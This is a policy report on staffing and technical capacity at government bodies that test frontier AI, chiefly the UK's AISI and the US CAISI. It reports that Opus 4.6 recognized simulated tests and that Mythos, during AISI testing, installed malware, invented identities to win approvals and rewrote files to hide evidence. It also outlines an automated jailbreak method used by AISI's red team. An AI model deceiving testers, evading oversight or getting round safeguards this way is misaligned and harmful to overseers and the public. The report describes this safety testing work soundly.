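# Staffing and technical competence in the government bodies that oversee frontier AI

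## What overseeing frontier AI asks of a government workforce

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them, which a small number of companies do. Since 2023 several governments have created bodies to test the models or regulate their makers. The main ones are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the testing center in the US Commerce Department (CAISI, renamed CAISSI by October 2026), and the AI Office of the European Commission, which enforces the EU AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. These bodies recruit from the same small pool of researchers as companies that pay many times more. A government's knowledge of the models, beyond what the companies choose to tell it, depends largely on whether these bodies can find and keep competent people.

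Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, gave AISI an early copy. AISI's testers had three working days to examine whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if it were put to work inside an AI company. Anthropic published their findings in the model's system card, the technical and safety report that a developer releases with a model. The testers found no sabotage. But when they showed the model one real conversation and one simulated one, it identified the simulation 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor and 50% for guessing. AISI acknowledged that a model may behave well in a test because it has recognized the test. It added that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios, and that a model might sabotage very rarely or only when confident of escaping notice. Apollo Research, a private testing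 organization that also had early copies, noticed that the model's outputs mentioned being tested. It declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments that might have resolved the question would have taken too long.

Anthropic kept the release decision for itself. Where the law gives that decision to an agency, an official has to make it based on findings like these.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as finding software flaws or deceiving its testers. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking; AISI's three days covered only a small part of this problem. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Definitions differ, and a forecaster who requires AGI to match the best people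 in every profession will give a later date than one who requires only competent office work. Officials' beliefs about AGI and alignment, some of them probably mistaken, affect how much testing they think is worth funding.

### The work, task by task

To oversee a frontier model, a government first needs access to it. In the United States, that access is voluntary under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order provides for a framework in which developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, if the model's hacking ability passes a classified threshold. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access*, and some industry officials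 had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The White House finished the framework in August, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

A government has to bargain for the depth of its access as well as the number of days. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, testers send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to the words it might have written. White-box access opens the whole system and lets testers retrain it. Depth matters because a safeguard can hide an ability. A model that refuses to explain how to make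 a toxin may still be able to, and anyone who finds a way round the refusal will get the explanation. Deeper access also brings a risk of leaked trade secrets and takes up the developer's staff time, though Charnock and colleagues think that nondisclosure agreements, restricted accounts and other practices from older industries can deal with most of these problems.

Charnock and colleagues find that outside testers still get days rather than weeks. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation made with an AI model's help and only spot-checked, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most serious risks. Whoever negotiates access therefore needs a lawyer's understanding of confidentiality terms and has to know which depth of access, over how many days, would reveal which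 danger. Governments have plenty of lawyers, but the people who know what access a test requires are mostly those who have run such tests.

Running an evaluation takes both subject experts and machine-learning engineers. One example is DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI developed in partnership with CAISI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts chose its 600 questions, reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them, and Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on them. The test aims to estimate uplift, the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. The best models answered about 67% correctly, and models usually answered even when they had identified a possible harmful use of the chemistry. Chemists are needed to judge which of those answers would help a poisoner, and engineers to make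 sure every model is tested under the same conditions.

Agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps without a person prompting each one, make the engineering harder. Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluations, told AP for its November 2026 report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that older methods check only the final result, such as whether a flight was booked, and can miss a serious mistake along the way. New staff also have no agreed manual to learn from. That same month, CAISI was still seeking public comment on a draft about measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. Staff therefore have to invent part of the job themselves, which takes scarce research skills.

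Much of that skill is outside government. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists SecureBio for biological risks, Pattern Labs for hacking, Apollo Research for deception and METR for dangers such as a model copying itself beyond its developer's control. It also lists AISI and CAISI for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Governments have had their own experts in those subjects for decades, and CAISI can borrow them from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, as NewsGhana noted in *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

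Government needs staff who can evaluate the arguments in developers' safety reports. In a separate report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by the model was "very low but not negligible." METR (2026) reviewed that report claim by claim, including the claims that Anthropic's tests had found no evidence of dangerous hidden goals and that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from tests of that kind. The first claim depends on the second, because finding no hidden goals would prove little if the model could hide them. AISI's figures on how well the model recognizes a simulation are directly relevant to whether it could. A good lawyer could spot the dependence, but judging whether the model really lacks the ability takes someone who has tried to catch a model hiding its goals.

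Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models cross the classified threshold. Mingyan (Iris) Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the same person sets the standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch an error. Liu would bring in federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on developers for funding, but concedes that this would take time, a serious drawback under a 30-day limit. The decision requires weighing doubtful evidence against security, commerce and law. Senior officials do that for medicines, floods and terrorism, and they can apply the same skill here if someone they trust can tell them how far to rely on three days of testing.

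Where there is a law to enforce, a regulator needs investigators, litigators and technical witnesses who can challenge the company's engineers. The US order expressly creates no licensing requirement, so American testers have little to enforce under it, while the EU's AI Office has to police companies' legal duties. A regulator can do this without matching a company's whole research staff. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that much of the most advanced evaluation work will always happen inside the companies, and that governments need enough in-house ability to audit it.

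### How civil services hire

Most civil service hiring rules began as defenses against patronage. In Britain, the Northcote–Trevelyan report of 1854 urged recruitment by open examination instead of family connection. The US Congress introduced competitive examinations through the Pendleton Act of 1883, after a disappointed office-seeker shot President Garfield. Later governments added rules for security and independence. These rules all have respectable purposes, but they hinder hiring more when the country has only a handful of plausible candidates for a job.

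| Rule | Purpose | Cost when candidates are few |
|---|---|---|
| Graded pay | Equal pay for equal work; no favors at public expense | Managers cannot come near a company's offer |
| Open competition on merit | A fair chance for every citizen; no jobs for friends | Advertising and ranking take months, and good candidates accept other offers |
| Nationality rules | Loyalty and the protection of state secrets | They exclude many researchers in a very international field |
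| Security vetting | Protection of classified material and of companies' secrets | Delay, and long residence requirements |
| Fixed-term contracts | No lifelong post for a passing need; fresh knowledge | People leave once they know the job, often for the industry they oversaw |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Independence from the companies | The people with the most recent experience have the most to give up |

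*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that fixed pay scales and slow hiring can keep experts out of government, but observes that, as of April 2025, the British and American institutes had by most accounts hired capable staff. Both have relied on exceptions to the ordinary rules.

AISI's careers page lists some of its exceptions. Technical staff receive an allowance on top of the civil service salary. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, while policy and administrative staff must meet the ordinary nationality rules. Candidates for technical posts go through one or two skills assessments, which may include a coding test, and two to four interviews. The nationality exemption does not cover security vetting. The two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years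 of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten or more. Not every post requires vetting, but a researcher who moves to London to join AISI may wait years before seeing classified evidence about the risks the job concerns.

The main American exception is direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip parts of the normal competition where candidates are scarce. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, invokes it in a recruitment notice for technical staff, citing a "severe shortage of candidates." Ordinarily an agency rates and ranks applicants and gives military veterans a preference. Under direct hire, it skips both steps and refers everyone who meets the minimum qualifications to the hiring manager. This saves time but removes a safeguard against favoritism and a benefit Congress intended for veterans.

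The notice's other terms are standard for government jobs. The appointment may last up to four years without a new competition. New staff may have to serve a one-year trial, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them advances the public interest. They must also file a confidential financial statement within 30 days of starting and every year after that. US law generally bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial stake, so a researcher who holds shares in a former employer will often have to sell them or avoid working on that company's models. In a body that oversees only a handful of companies, a researcher who must avoid one of them is unavailable for a large share of the work.

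### The generalist tradition and the informed buyer

Promotion customs, as well as hiring rules, affect who ends up in charge. The British civil service, and others influenced by it, long gave senior posts to generalists, who are chosen for administrative, legal or political skill and move between departments every few years. Promotion goes to those who can write a clear brief, steer a bill through parliament and keep several ministries in agreement. In 1968 the Fulton Committee attacked this arrangement as a cult of the amateur that kept scientists and engineers out of positions of responsibility.

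Generalists are more useful in overseeing AI than their critics suggest. A finding about a model has no effect until someone turns it into a budget line, a legal order or advice that a minister will read, and researchers are often bad at this. Rotating between posts also keeps officials from growing too close to one industry. Specialists have blind spots too, and someone who has spent ten years on biological weapons may underrate every other danger. But generalists struggle when they have no specialist to consult or cannot tell good advice from bad. Last year's AI methods may already be out of date, and an official who rotates in for two years spends much of that time learning the vocabulary.

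When outside experts do a government's technical work, the government must at least be what public administration calls an informed buyer, with enough knowledge to specify, judge and refuse what they supply. The idea took shape in American defense and space contracting. In 1962 a review under David Bell, President Kennedy's budget director, warned that government had handed so much research to contractors that it risked losing the competence to supervise them. Donald Kettl, a scholar of public administration, developed the argument in *Sharing Power* (1993), writing that government needs to be a "smart buyer." British nuclear regulators ask the same of the companies they license, using the term "intelligent customer."

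Under this idea, an agency overseeing frontier AI does not have to match the companies, but the requirement is still demanding. To specify a test like DualChem, an agency needs someone who knows which chemistry matters and who will insist on questions that no model has seen in training. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that governments need their own tests for this reason. Scale has a commercial interest in making such tests, but the reasoning is sound, since a model trained on a test's questions will score well whatever its real ability. Rejecting a weak evaluation is harder than specifying a good one, because the agency must be able to get a better one, from its own staff or another supplier, before the model comes out. A company that hires its own evaluators does not face that pressure, and AP points out that the large developers can limit those evaluators' access or stop using them.

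### Four kinds of failure

When oversight goes wrong, people tend to blame the government's lack of expertise, which can mean at least four different problems, each with its own remedy. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) separates some of them by scoring an oversight body's resources and expertise as a separate criterion under institutional capacity and authority.

An oversight body may have too few people. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) compares the EU's AI Office with METR, which employed 30 people to work almost entirely on risks from agents, while the AI Office has a far wider remit. Money and faster hiring can fix a staff shortage, within limits. More testers could have run more scenarios on Opus 4.6 in three days, but they could not have shortened the time Apollo thought it would need to devise new experiments.

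An oversight office may have enough people but the wrong skills. If it hires only lawyers and economists, however able, it can fill every post and still be unable to run an evaluation. A larger budget will not help if the job descriptions and selection panels stay the same, because the office will hire more people with the skills it already has.

Skilled people may also lack influence. Executive Order 14409 gives the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, a consulting role in designing the test process, but does not list it among those the NSA director must consult about which models count. The NSA has highly skilled hackers of its own, so its decision may still be well informed. But CAISI could be right about a model and have no assured way to affect the outcome. More recruitment may do nothing to fix this, but changing who reports to whom would help.

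The last problem is a lack of legal power. AISI has skilled staff whose findings developers have used, but it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release. The Next Web repeated the report in *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* but did not independently confirm it. Anthropic gave no public reason. Testing after release can still find faults, as eWeek observed in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, but by then it is too late for the developer to change its safeguards before launch. Higher salaries at AISI would not have secured access to the model. That would have required an act of Parliament, and even Parliament might have struggled to compel an American company to hand over a model it was not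 selling in Britain.

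## The UK AI Security Institute: hiring outside the normal pay scale

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak told The New York Times (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026) that the pace of AI development had surprised even the three executives. His government created a Frontier AI Taskforce with £100 million, and in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park, he announced the institute that succeeded it. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded the institute and became its chair, wanted it to work like a startup inside government, free of much of the usual bureaucracy.

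The Labour government that followed kept the institute and changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, published by DSIT, the institute's parent department, the minister Peter Kyle promised that its work would not change. The announcement also ruled out bias and freedom of speech as subjects and added a criminal misuse team, to be run jointly with the Home Office. This narrowed the recruiters' search to people who understand weapons, hacking, crime and the models themselves.

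In August 2025, AISI said it had about 250 staff, some 90 of them technical, according to *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article in Transformer, an AI policy news site. By June 2026, AISI's recruitment notice *Director AISI* listed about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in May, probably including only technical staff. If the two AISI totals cover the same kinds of worker, its workforce shrank by a fifth in under a year while its technical staff grew. But AISI also uses secondees and consultants, and one total could include them while the other doesn't.

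The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a budget of £66 million a year, according to its *About* page in June 2026, and priority access to government computing worth more than £1.5 billion. The New York Times puts the government's total backing at £360 million. The US center CAISI receives funding equal to about an eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to an Associated Press calculation in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, published by WSOC-TV.

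### Building a salary of £145,000

The civil service already has a separate pay framework for digital, data and technology jobs, which lets departments pay programmers more than the ordinary grades allow. AISI pays its researchers outside that framework too, because it says the work needs deep expertise in frontier AI. It places each successful candidate on one of five levels according to role and experience. The level determines the base salary, and a technical talent allowance raises this to the total AISI wants to offer. AISI pays the allowance monthly along with the base salary, but the employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base.

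Two advertisements from the AI Security Institute show how the formula has changed. The older one, *Cyber Security researcher*, was published after the institute changed its name in February 2025. The newer one, an *Expression of Interest* for researchers on the control of AI agents, was open in August 2026.

| Level | Total pay in both advertisements | Base salary, older | Base salary, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
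| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £39,850 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 |

Total pay at the top level is still £145,000 in 2026, which is a cut after inflation. It used to consist of a base of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230, and now consists of a base of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395. Base salaries rose by between 8% and 12%, and AISI cut allowances by the same number of pounds. A new researcher at the top level gains only through the pension, because the higher base adds about £1,700 a year in contributions at the current rate.

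Transformer reported in 2025 that technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures, and in a few cases hundreds of millions of dollars. Even $1 million, the low end of that range, is about five times AISI's ceiling of about $195,000. The allowance does not make AISI's pay competitive with the companies', but it roughly doubles what the civil service would otherwise pay a senior researcher. That may be enough for someone who already wants the job and needs to afford rent in London.

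Many AISI staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages, according to The New York Times, and some described their time in government as a "tour of duty." Xander Davies, who at 25 led the team that attacks models' safeguards, went there from Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. A tour of duty is temporary, however, and the older advertisement asked candidates to stay for at least 24 months.

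AISI still regards pay as an unsolved problem. In July 2026 it advertised for someone to work on allowances, retention and individual pay cases for senior staff. Its notice, *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, described these as top priorities for the director and the chief technical officer. The job paid £44,620, on the ordinary scale, and involved helping to design packages for people earning three times as much.

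That post came without visa sponsorship, unlike the technical ones. Every recruit must pass a criminal record check and the government's baseline security check before starting. For technical posts, AISI also strongly prefers people who could obtain counter-terrorist clearance. That clearance has a residence requirement, so a researcher arriving from California may be eligible for the job but less attractive to AISI than an equally good candidate who has been living in London.

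### Skipping the open competition

Higher pay does not help if a candidate has accepted another offer before the panel meets. British law requires the civil service to appoint on merit after a fair and open competition, and an independent regulator, the Civil Service Commission, enforces the rule. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how AISI approached the regulator in 2024, complaining that its candidates were used to starting work about a week after applying.

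Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Commission exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it, or if the appointment is part of a government employment program. AISI's department argued the first ground, saying that it had to build the team quickly to meet an urgent goal and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills. The Commission then tried a new approach, which it called "Class Approvals." It approved a type of post in advance and let AISI fill a small number of these posts without the usual competition, provided AISI met conditions on the role and the selection method.

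The conditions included several technical and behavioral interviews. AISI had to report regularly on how it used the exceptions, and as its reporting improved, the Commission raised the number AISI could make. The Commission also publishes the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 and above. It has since extended the approach to other organizations. Kate Owen, the Commission's chief executive, denies that any of this lowered standards.

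She may be right, but the Commission was describing its own pilot and gave no figures for how many people AISI hired this way, how much time it saved or how the recruits compared with those hired through open competition. Publication is a limited safeguard because Pay Band 2 is the director grade of the senior civil service, well above the grades on which AISI bases its researchers' pay. Most of those researchers would never appear on the list, so the public has to trust the Commission to monitor their hiring closely. The risk of favoritism is also higher than usual in frontier AI safety, because interviewers and candidates have often worked in the same few companies and university groups.

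AISI still uses open competition. The older cyber advertisement promised one. Under the 2026 *Expression of Interest*, which makes no such promise, researchers send in their details and AISI contacts them if a suitable post comes up there or in a related government team. The appointment could then follow either route.

People can also join on secondment, which means their existing employer, such as a university, lends them for a period. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page mentions both secondments and consulting contracts, with benefits that may differ from those of employees. A secondment lets a researcher try government without resigning a secure post, which matters more to a professor than a few thousand pounds would, but the institute loses the researcher when the secondment ends.

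### Who runs it

AISI advertised its director's post in June 2026 at a salary of £100,000, with a range up to £162,500. A director who started at the bottom of the range would earn less than a Level 5 researcher. The director would lead AISI jointly with a chief research officer of equal rank. The chief research officer would be responsible for the science, the director for policy, national security and operations, and both for strategy. Candidates for director needed a strong understanding of AI systems or a proven ability to acquire technical expertise quickly, so an able generalist could apply. A generalist director would in effect work alongside a specialist whom they could not simply overrule. AISI expected the director to stay for three years, but this was not a contractual requirement.

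Henry de Zoete was director by early September 2026. He took over from Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, who had been interim director since September 2025. De Zoete and Nate Burnikell now lead AISI, and they signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as its directors at the end of November.

The technical leadership changed as well. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, was AISI's chief technology officer and from August 2025 also the prime minister's adviser on AI, dividing her time between the two offices (UK government, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*, 2025). She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances. She remains at AISI as vice-chair and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution (Cabinet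 Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Geoffrey Irving, who previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, was chief scientist in June, but by November AISI's careers page listed him as the former chief scientist. In October AISI was inviting expressions of interest in the post of research director.

So AISI replaced or lost most of its best-known leaders within about six months. None of these changes is evidence that low pay drove anyone out, and a body with more than 100 technical staff should be able to survive them. But they do show how much depended on a few people. Leung was both the prime minister's AI adviser and AISI's technical chief, and she left both full-time posts on the same day.

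### What the staff have produced

AISI's work most clearly changed what ministers did in the case of Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but kept from the public because it might find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. The New York Times reported that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for testing. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement, and ministers then cited them in a warning to British companies, *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*. AISI had found Mythos substantially better at attacking computer systems than any model it had tested before. It also estimated that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months earlier.

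One of the tests behind such findings is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours, but models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed it much faster. To build and run a test like this, AISI needs people who know how real intrusions unfold and people who can get the best performance out of a model. The ministers who signed the letter needed a team in their own government that had both skills and could report within days.

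Davies's red team tests safeguards by asking a model for something dangerous, such as the ingredients for making anthrax. When the model refuses, the team uses an algorithm to send it thousands of variations of the request until one works. The team broke the safeguards on OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. It passes its findings to the company, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested.

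Those are largely AISI's own claims, but the developers' documents support them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and its sister model Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. A company has little reason to credit an outsider with finding a flaw that doesn't exist. The system cards don't show how many flaws AISI missed, and outsiders have no good way to estimate that number because AISI keeps much of its research private.

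In the summer of 2026, AISI's testers watched Mythos try to install malicious software, invent identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrite files to hide the evidence. The researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. AISI said such risks had never before emerged so clearly without explicit prompting.

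AISI also does work that is closer to ordinary science. It published a study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people, and it released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use. It has measured how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed models at hacking. It found that recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Governments can use that figure to estimate how long they have before a dangerous ability becomes freely available, and no company has an obvious duty to produce it.

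AISI reached its largest audience in November 2026, when its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. They told him that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had come much closer in recent months, and that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham read part of the letter's conclusion to a committee of MPs, including the directors' admission that they "remain highly uncertain." He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also gave AISI the diplomatic task of publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

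It is hard to say how much of this was AISI's doing. A cyberattack had just disabled services at the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thought that it had taken both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI, and that he should have been so sooner. AISI had been publishing alarming results for months. Still, when events made the prime minister want advice, he had a technical body of his own to ask, which could give him a different view from the companies'.

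### Testing by invitation

AISI's hiring has worked by most reasonable standards. That doesn't ensure it can oversee frontier AI, because it can't approve or ban models and sees them early only by invitation. Labour's election manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. By December 2025 the government had not introduced a bill to do this, which the LabourList opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) criticised. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would receive statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems, at the point where people use them (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Her argument suits a medical chatbot or a lending system, but it applies less well to a model whose main danger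 is misuse by hackers, because no regulator supervises them.

For three years, voluntary access looked like a reasonable substitute. In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organizations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September, Mythos 5.1 became the first Anthropic model that AISI had not been able to test in advance, though similar American organizations did get access. The government replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and that the week before it had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, ahead of its release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

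The reply did not hold up for long. On September 25, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. This was Anthropic's second refusal within a month. British officials had already told the Financial Times that they saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. The US government had also temporarily barred foreign users from two Anthropic models in June, so a company's goodwill may not be enough to guarantee access.

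Losing access, which no law guarantees, would damage recruitment too. AISI cannot match the companies' pay, but it can offer researchers the chance to work on several companies' models before release, which ranks high on its list of reasons to join. A researcher who can study only released models could do much the same work at a university, with more freedom to publish. Pre-release access is also part of the reason that the staff AISI has hired through allowances and exceptions work there.

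The depth of that access is also in dispute. According to The New York Times, AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained. AISI says its collaborations give it privileged access to companies' "development approaches." Both could be true if companies discuss their safety methods but withhold the details of training. A tester judging whether a model might be hiding its goals would want those training details most.

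The LabourList article proposes making AISI the regulator, since it already has the expertise. This would give AISI access to the models of any company that wants to sell in Britain. But developers show AISI their faults partly because it cannot punish them for what it finds, and a company facing a fine would send lawyers to meetings along with its engineers. AISI would also need its own investigators and litigators, and the technical allowance was not designed for them. Alternatively, AISI could remain the testing laboratory, while another body gets the legal power to demand models and could then pass them to AISI.

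Accountability to Parliament is a smaller difficulty. Byrne (2026), the chair of a House of Commons committee, complained in a letter to de Zoete, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away. Freedom from bureaucracy helps the institute hire quickly, but MPs can reasonably expect it to answer their letters promptly too.

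### Closeness to the companies

AISI depends on the companies it examines for more than access to their models. According to the UK government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, an AISI-run fund that gives alignment research grants, and Microsoft also offered support. OpenAI's pledge is about a fifth of the fund's total of more than £27 million. AISI also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Several of AISI's leaders came from the companies, which are also the obvious next employers for many of its researchers. A researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic in two years may hesitate to write a harsh report about it.

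Most of these concerns have decent answers. The Alignment Project's money goes to more than 60 research teams around the world, so OpenAI is not paying for its own test results. People who have trained frontier models know where the faults are likely to be, and almost nobody has trained one outside the companies. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest, before the company's value rose from around $4 billion to a possible $900 billion. AISI has also published findings that embarrassed Anthropic and OpenAI, which is evidence against the idea that they have captured it. But the Mythos 5.1 episode makes the worry more serious. If a company can withdraw access without giving a reason, AISI's staff have to wonder whether their next critical report will lose them access to the next model, and they may soften it without being asked.

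The public evidence on departures is too thin to support a confident claim that AISI is training staff for the industry. Leung's new fellowship is at a university institution. Antony Declercq, AISI's former head of institutional strategy, went to a research institute, as RAND's *Antony Declercq* profile shows. Friederike Grosse-Holz left for the EU's AI Office, and at least two people moved the other way in 2025. But these are only the moves that happen to be public, and policy specialists are easier to trace than engineers. Assessing the claim would require figures for how many technical staff leave each year and how many of them join a company whose models they have tested.

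Parliament has begun to ask about the rules. In September 2026, after the resignation of the chair of ARIA, a separate government agency that funds research, Byrne asked ministers whether they would review the restrictions on moving between senior public posts and major technology companies, particularly in AI. Stricter rules would make AISI's findings easier to trust but recruitment harder, because researchers who had already given up most of a market salary to join would also have to accept a limit on their next job. AISI could pay people for the months in which it barred them from joining a developer, as some banks do, but that would require another exception to the pay rules.

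## The US testing center CAISI: a small budget and changing leaders

President Biden's administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, in November 2023, the same month that Britain set up its own testing center. The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, started in February 2024 with a budget of $10 million, according to an unsigned wiki, EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. The center's annual appropriation was still $10 million in 2026. By then it had its third name, and it lost two directors in three months that year.

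### Two new names

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The institute had never had the power to limit anyone. Under Biden, the leading companies had voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it and follow its testing guidelines.

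CAISI's priorities did change, however. NIST (2026) did not mention alignment when it listed the center's five areas of focus in a March 2026 presentation. The five areas were helping American AI spread through the economy, promoting it abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries.

The staff changed less than the leadership. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer in July 2026 that it was still testing frontier models and doing research as it had under Biden. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's models, was still its head of AI safety. The Associated Press mentions departures in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* but doesn't give a number.

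CAISI was renamed a second time after Trump told federal agencies in September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The order did not change existing regulations, contracts or grants, according to Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The center's purpose stayed much the same. Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research.

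The new name is awkward for a body whose job is careful measurement. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that outperforms people at every intellectual task, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* pointed out that today's models don't meet that description. The center will need a different term if it ever has to warn officials that a model is approaching that level.

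### What the testers can do

Transformer reports that CAISI is widely seen as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards weakened or removed. CAISI can also test in classified settings, which matters because a tester may need to compare a model's answer about a nuclear or biological weapon with classified information to judge whether it is dangerously accurate.

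CAISI gets this access through agreements it negotiates with each developer. Its relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic date from the Biden years. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release. It also said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the three new agreements without explanation.

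A small center can do more if other organizations do part of the work. DualChem, the chemistry test described earlier, came out of a research and development agreement that CAISI and Scale AI announced in February 2025. The government chose chemistry, and FedScoop quotes Scale's Max Fenkell offering to build similar tests in any field the government cares about. In March 2026, CAISI also partnered with OpenMined, a nonprofit, to develop ways of evaluating a system while keeping its data confidential. CAISI still needs enough specialists of its own to judge such work.

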